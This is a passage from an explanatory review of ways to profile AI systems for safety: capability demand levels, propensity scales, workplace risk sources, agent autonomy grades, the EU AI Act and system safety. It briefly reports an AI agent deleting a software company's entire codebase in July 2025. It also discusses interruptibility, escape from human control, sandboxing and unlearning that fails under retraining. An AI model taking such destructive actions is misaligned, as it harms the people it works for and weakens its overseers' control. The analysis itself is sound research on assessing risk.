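The demand levels have an advantage on unfamiliar material, where an operator most needs a prediction. They also require little computing time once the questions have ratings. The classifier took 4 seconds to train for each model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model. Accuracy still declines as the material becomes less familiar, most of all for the reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

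Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this decline to a shortage of very difficult questions. They propose a second rubric that would divide level 5 and above into further levels, up to 10 and beyond. The shortage matters more now because current models are much stronger than o1. The questions are also all text, and few involve extended action like that of a coding agent.

The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for general readers, reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks, including for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 version of the paper reports an AUROC for GPT-4o of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. An AUROC is not a percentage of correct predictions, so the paper's 0.88 is not equivalent to the article's 88 per cent.

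### What a system tends to do

A model may be able to give good financial advice but tend to recommend gambles. Researchers call such a tendency a propensity, as opposed to a capability. More capability generally helps with a task, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, again including Hernández-Orallo, therefore give each question an ideal band for the propensity, with a lower and an upper limit.

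One example offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the best choice is the chance of $30. A very cautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. On a scale of risk aversion from −3 to +3, the band for this question is from −3 to 1.

The probability of success is proportional to σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)). Here θ is the system's propensity, l and u are the limits of the band, a sets how sharply success changes at the limits, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adjust the formula so that success is certain in the middle of the band and about 50 per cent likely at each limit. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1, leaving a rising curve that is a standard model of capability. To measure a system's propensity,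 they find the value of θ that best fits its right and wrong answers.

They tried this on 12 language models and four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. They gave each model instructions of graded strength to push each propensity in both directions. The measured propensity usually followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity. Some models barely responded to the instructions, and Nemo had a correlation of only 0.12 for introversion. Without any instructions, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is strongly risk-seeking.

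Adding propensities to the capability scales improved predictions only slightly. On six existing benchmarks not designed around propensities, it raised the AUROC by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor. On familiar benchmarks the gain was 0.0015, which was not statistically significant. Propensities have little chance to affect answers to exam questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect them to matter more in long tasks and social settings, but have not yet tested this. They also count a correct answer as success, though it may not be a safe action.

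*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method in October to 28 propensities, with 8,376 questions. One language model wrote each question for an intended band, and another rated the band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of the questions, and both limits of the band were within one level for 83.2 per cent. Romero and colleagues point out that this checks only whether the questions are consistent with the rubrics. They have not yet used the battery to measure any AI system. The battery covers the need for power and Machiavellianism, both of which could bear on safety, but it has no scale for resisting interruption, or for the disposition to self-modify that the 2019 paper had already linked to safety.

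## Reception and use in risk assessment

The 2019 lists received an early response that December in a review comparing the year's AI safety research for donors. The reviewer considered some of the characteristics well established and others fairly new. A few, such as the need for spare batteries, seemed relevant only to near-term safety.

The batteries come from the exploratory list, where Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that every system needs energy and that engineers often give critical systems their own supply. A battery keeps a traffic controller running through a power cut, but it also means that nobody can stop the controller by cutting the mains. This makes batteries a less clear example of a near-term issue, because interruptibility is a long-term concern too.

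The team continued the work in its 2020 study of how safety research is spread across techniques and artefacts. The paper's influence on other researchers is harder to trace, because later schemes can resemble it without drawing on it. Two of these, one from German workplace safety and one from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, don't include the paper in their references. The German one has 153 references, including two other works that Shahar Avin wrote or co-wrote. Both schemes are best treated as parallel developments, although two reference lists are not enough to show how widely other researchers have used the paper.

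### Sources of risk in the workplace

The German scheme, set out in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. By this definition, a characteristic is not in itself a risk. For example, a program that recommends films and one that steers a forklift may be equally opaque, but only the forklift can crush someone.

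They therefore put their list inside a risk-management process, which they adapted from international standards for machinery and medical devices:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, considering the possible damage, the benefits and the costs.
2. Define the system's purpose, identify the hazards, and estimate how severe and how likely the harm is. The likelihood depends on how exposed people are, how often a hazardous event occurs and whether anyone can avoid the harm.
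3. Evaluate the result, often with an independent third party.
4. Reduce any unacceptable risk, then check what risk remains and whether the remedy has created new ones.
5. Monitor the product after release, and correct or withdraw it if necessary.

The practice of monitoring AI systems after release is borrowed from medical devices. A device interacts with the body in too many ways for its manufacturer to test them all before sale, and an AI system in an open environment poses the same problem.

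The list of eight sources of risk belongs to the second step. Three are mainly ethical: fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The other five affect reliability: the complexity of the task and environment, transparency and explainability, security, hardware, and technological maturity. Several of the eight match entries in the 2019 lists. Under automation, for example, Steimers and Schneider ask whether a system can change itself, because one that keeps learning may drift from its specification.

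Technological maturity differs from the other entries in a profile. Assessors have had less time to discover a new method's faults, but newness itself doesn't make the method dangerous. The 2019 paper includes only properties that cause safety or danger, so maturity probably wouldn't qualify. It still helps assessors judge how far to trust the other entries.

One example shows how a characteristic can lead to a design change. Suppose a robot arm that works beside people must never grab a person. Recognising people is difficult because they vary so much in appearance, so Steimers and Schneider suggest allowing the arm to grip only certain workpieces, which engineers can specify completely. This makes the task much simpler and removes that danger by design. Safety standards rank this above adding a guard, and a guard above a printed warning. However, the new rule covers only gripping, so the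 arm could still hit someone as it swings.

They also checked their list against fatal accidents, including a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They asked whether an assessment using the list would have had to address the technical faults that investigators found. The list did well but lacked an entry for hardware, which had contributed to some of the accidents, so they added one. The 2019 exploratory list already included hardware among the resources a system depends on.

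This is a useful test of whether a list is complete. It is weaker evidence that the list predicts accidents, because Steimers and Schneider already knew what had gone wrong and judged the matches themselves. They also looked only at systems that had failed. Testing whether a characteristic predicts accidents would require comparing these systems with similar ones that had run safely.

### Four grades for an agent

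Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI agents on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple goal, through balancing many subgoals, to generating new goals. Generality means breadth, as it usually does, unlike in Burden and Hernández-Orallo's measure.

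The autonomy levels are adapted from a scale that the car industry uses for driving automation. The "principal" is usually the person or group directing the agent.

| Level | What the system does | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 None | Acts only as the principal dictates | Dictates every action |
| A.1 Restricted | Performs a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
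| A.2 Partial | Performs a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over at any time |
| A.3 Intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 High | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5 Full | Performs all tasks | Has no oversight or control |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't recommend aiming for autonomy level A.5, which they consider undesirable unless strict limits contain what the system can do. Steimers and Schneider use "autonomy" more narrowly, for a system that can change its own goals or area of operation without oversight. They argue that no current system qualifies, because people choose the algorithm, the training data and the task. A driverless taxi that is highly autonomous on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme is therefore not autonomous by this definition.

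Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assess an agent's efficacy by combining the size of its effects with the kind of environment it acts in. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it handles tangible objects directly.

| Environment | No effect (observation only) | Constrained effect | Intermediate effect | Comprehensive effect |
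|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

They then profile four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control; and a Waymo self-driving car.

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
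| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but people start and end its games, and it can affect only the result. The Waymo car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four, although it handles a narrower range of tasks than either language model.

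Each of the four grades points to a different kind of safeguard, so combining them into a single risk score would lose useful information. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough at A.1, while an agent at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. High efficacy calls for stricter safety measures. Complex goals make it harder to verify that an agent is doing what people want, and high generality is a reason for rules that apply across industries.

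The two language-model profiles cover different models from different companies, so the differences between them may not come only from the added tools. The chat assistant and coding agent described earlier share a model, so comparing them shows the effect of tools more clearly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that one model's profile "may vary hugely depending upon the environment it is put into", and recommend reassessing agents regularly in each deployment.

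### What the grades hide

Three very different situations receive the efficacy grade E.3. The first is constrained action in a physical environment, such as a gripper that moves boxes on a single shelf. The second is intermediate influence through people, such as an advice program that changes how a hospital's doctors prescribe. The third is comprehensive control of a simulation, such as a program that can rearrange an entire game world.

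The gripper could break someone's fingers, so it needs an emergency stop. The hospital would do better to check its system's advice, since a stop button would do little about prescriptions that doctors had already written. The game program may need neither safeguard. Requiring the same safeguards for every E.3 system would therefore protect some people poorly and waste effort elsewhere. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix a heuristic and suggest that it could also account for speed, scale and reversibility. A simpler improvement would be to report the row and column along with the grade.

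The three kinds of environment also don't cover every case. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a financial program that executes market trades worth millions rather than only recommending them. The trades are real, so the environment isn't simulated. No person acts on the program's behalf, so the environment isn't mediated, and the program handles no tangible objects, so it isn't physical in their sense. The three kinds also don't cover a coding agent that wipes a live database, much as the embodiment entry in the 2019 list didn't.

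Autonomy grades can depend on who assigns them. A.2 seems about right for the coding agent when it has to ask a person before most actions. In its default mode, a second model reviews its actions instead. An assessor who counts only human oversight might raise the grade to A.4, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow external control to come from another AI system, so another assessor could reasonably give a lower grade.

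This makes agreement between assessors an important test. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on exam questions, comparing a language model's ratings with those of five people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned their four profiles themselves and report no comparison with independent assessors. They also do not test whether systems with higher grades cause more incidents. They present the framework as preliminary and call for consistent ways to measure each dimension.

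### Limiting one trait at a time

Some researchers use traits to decide what not to build. More than 100 people, including scientists, AI developers and government researchers, contributed to the research priorities from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. The document treats systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence as the hardest to align or control. "Intelligence" here means competence at a task, which is close to capability.

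AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in this sense but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawnmower has only autonomy. A future car that drove better than any person would have both autonomy and intelligence, but the document rates its risk of escaping human control as negligible because it would be so narrow. The car could still kill a pedestrian, so a system whose profile makes one kind of harm unlikely can still pose a serious risk of another.

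The document proposes reducing risk by limiting any one of the three traits:

- To limit autonomy, developers can use sandboxing, which restricts what an agent is able to affect.
- To limit generality, they can use machine unlearning, which suppresses a model's knowledge or skills in a dangerous area.
- To limit intelligence, they can use a weaker system when a task doesn't need a stronger one.

These methods match the traits only loosely. A sandboxed agent might work for days without supervision, so in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms sandboxing reduces its efficacy more than its autonomy. Sandboxing can still be a good safeguard. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, which an agent that could write only to a copy couldn't have done.

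A model that has unlearned how to make biological weapons may still be able to translate, write programs and give legal advice, so its generality has hardly changed. Unlearning can also be fragile. Anyone who can download a model can retrain it, and even methods meant to resist tampering have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Limiting a model's intelligence may not prevent harm either, because people can sometimes divide a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, and a weaker model may be able to do them all.

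### From computing power to characteristics in EU law

Regulators need criteria they can apply to many models, which favours quantities that are easy to count. Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties.

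A developer can estimate this number before training ends. But it measures how much work went into making the model, and only roughly indicates what the model can do. It doesn't show whether someone has connected the model to a hospital's records.

Annex XIII of the Act has a broader list of criteria for deciding whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. Some concern how developers made the model, including its number of parameters, training data and computing power used. Others are closer to the characteristics in a profile. They include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The number of users also counts, because a fault in a widely used model can affect more people.

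The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, moves further towards profiling models by their characteristics. Its safety and security chapter treats a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as potential sources of systemic risk. Affordances are what the model's situation allows it to do, which depends on factors such as its tools and the level of human oversight.

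The compute threshold treats the chat assistant and the coding agent the same way, although their affordances differ greatly. The duties still fall mainly on the company that provides the model, which may not know about every program that other developers build around it. The threshold can be used to identify models that deserve attention, and a profile can help establish what the danger is.

### The setting and the team

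Even a detailed profile may give too much weight to the AI system itself. System safety, a branch of engineering with a long history in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, treats accidents as products of machines, people, procedures and incentives together. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe applies this view to AI, arguing that harm arises from the whole setting in which people use a system.

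A model's profile could be identical at two companies even though its users are in much more danger at one of them. For example, both companies might discover the same worrying behaviour in the model. One has a clear procedure for reporting problems and fixes the fault within a day, while managers at the other play down the report to protect a launch date.

The 2019 paper partly answers this objection, because its lists cover more than the machine itself. The known characteristics include whether people rely on the system to prevent harm, and the exploratory ones include social coupling, or how closely a system is bound up with people and other systems. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe that it can be hard to tell where a system ends, since AI may extend a person's thinking and people may perform part of a system's computation.

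The lists of characteristics omit operator training and how a company handles bad news. An assessor also cannot assume that adding a person makes a system safe. Steimers and Schneider point out that human oversight can introduce its own risks, because people may react too slowly or misunderstand the situation. An entry with only the words "a person supervises" does not show whether that person has the time, knowledge and authority to intervene.

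Teams of AI agents raise the same problem without any change in the people involved. A self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently from humans. Responsibility may also become unclear. For example, one agent may write a program and another review it. If developers set up each agent assuming the other will test the program, it may go untested, even though either agent would have tested it when working alone.

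Failures like this are hard to find in a laboratory because they often emerge only when agents interact. Where they occur, an assessor who profiled each agent separately would miss part of the risk. The assessor would also need to profile the team, including which agent is responsible for safety and what happens when an agent reports a problem.
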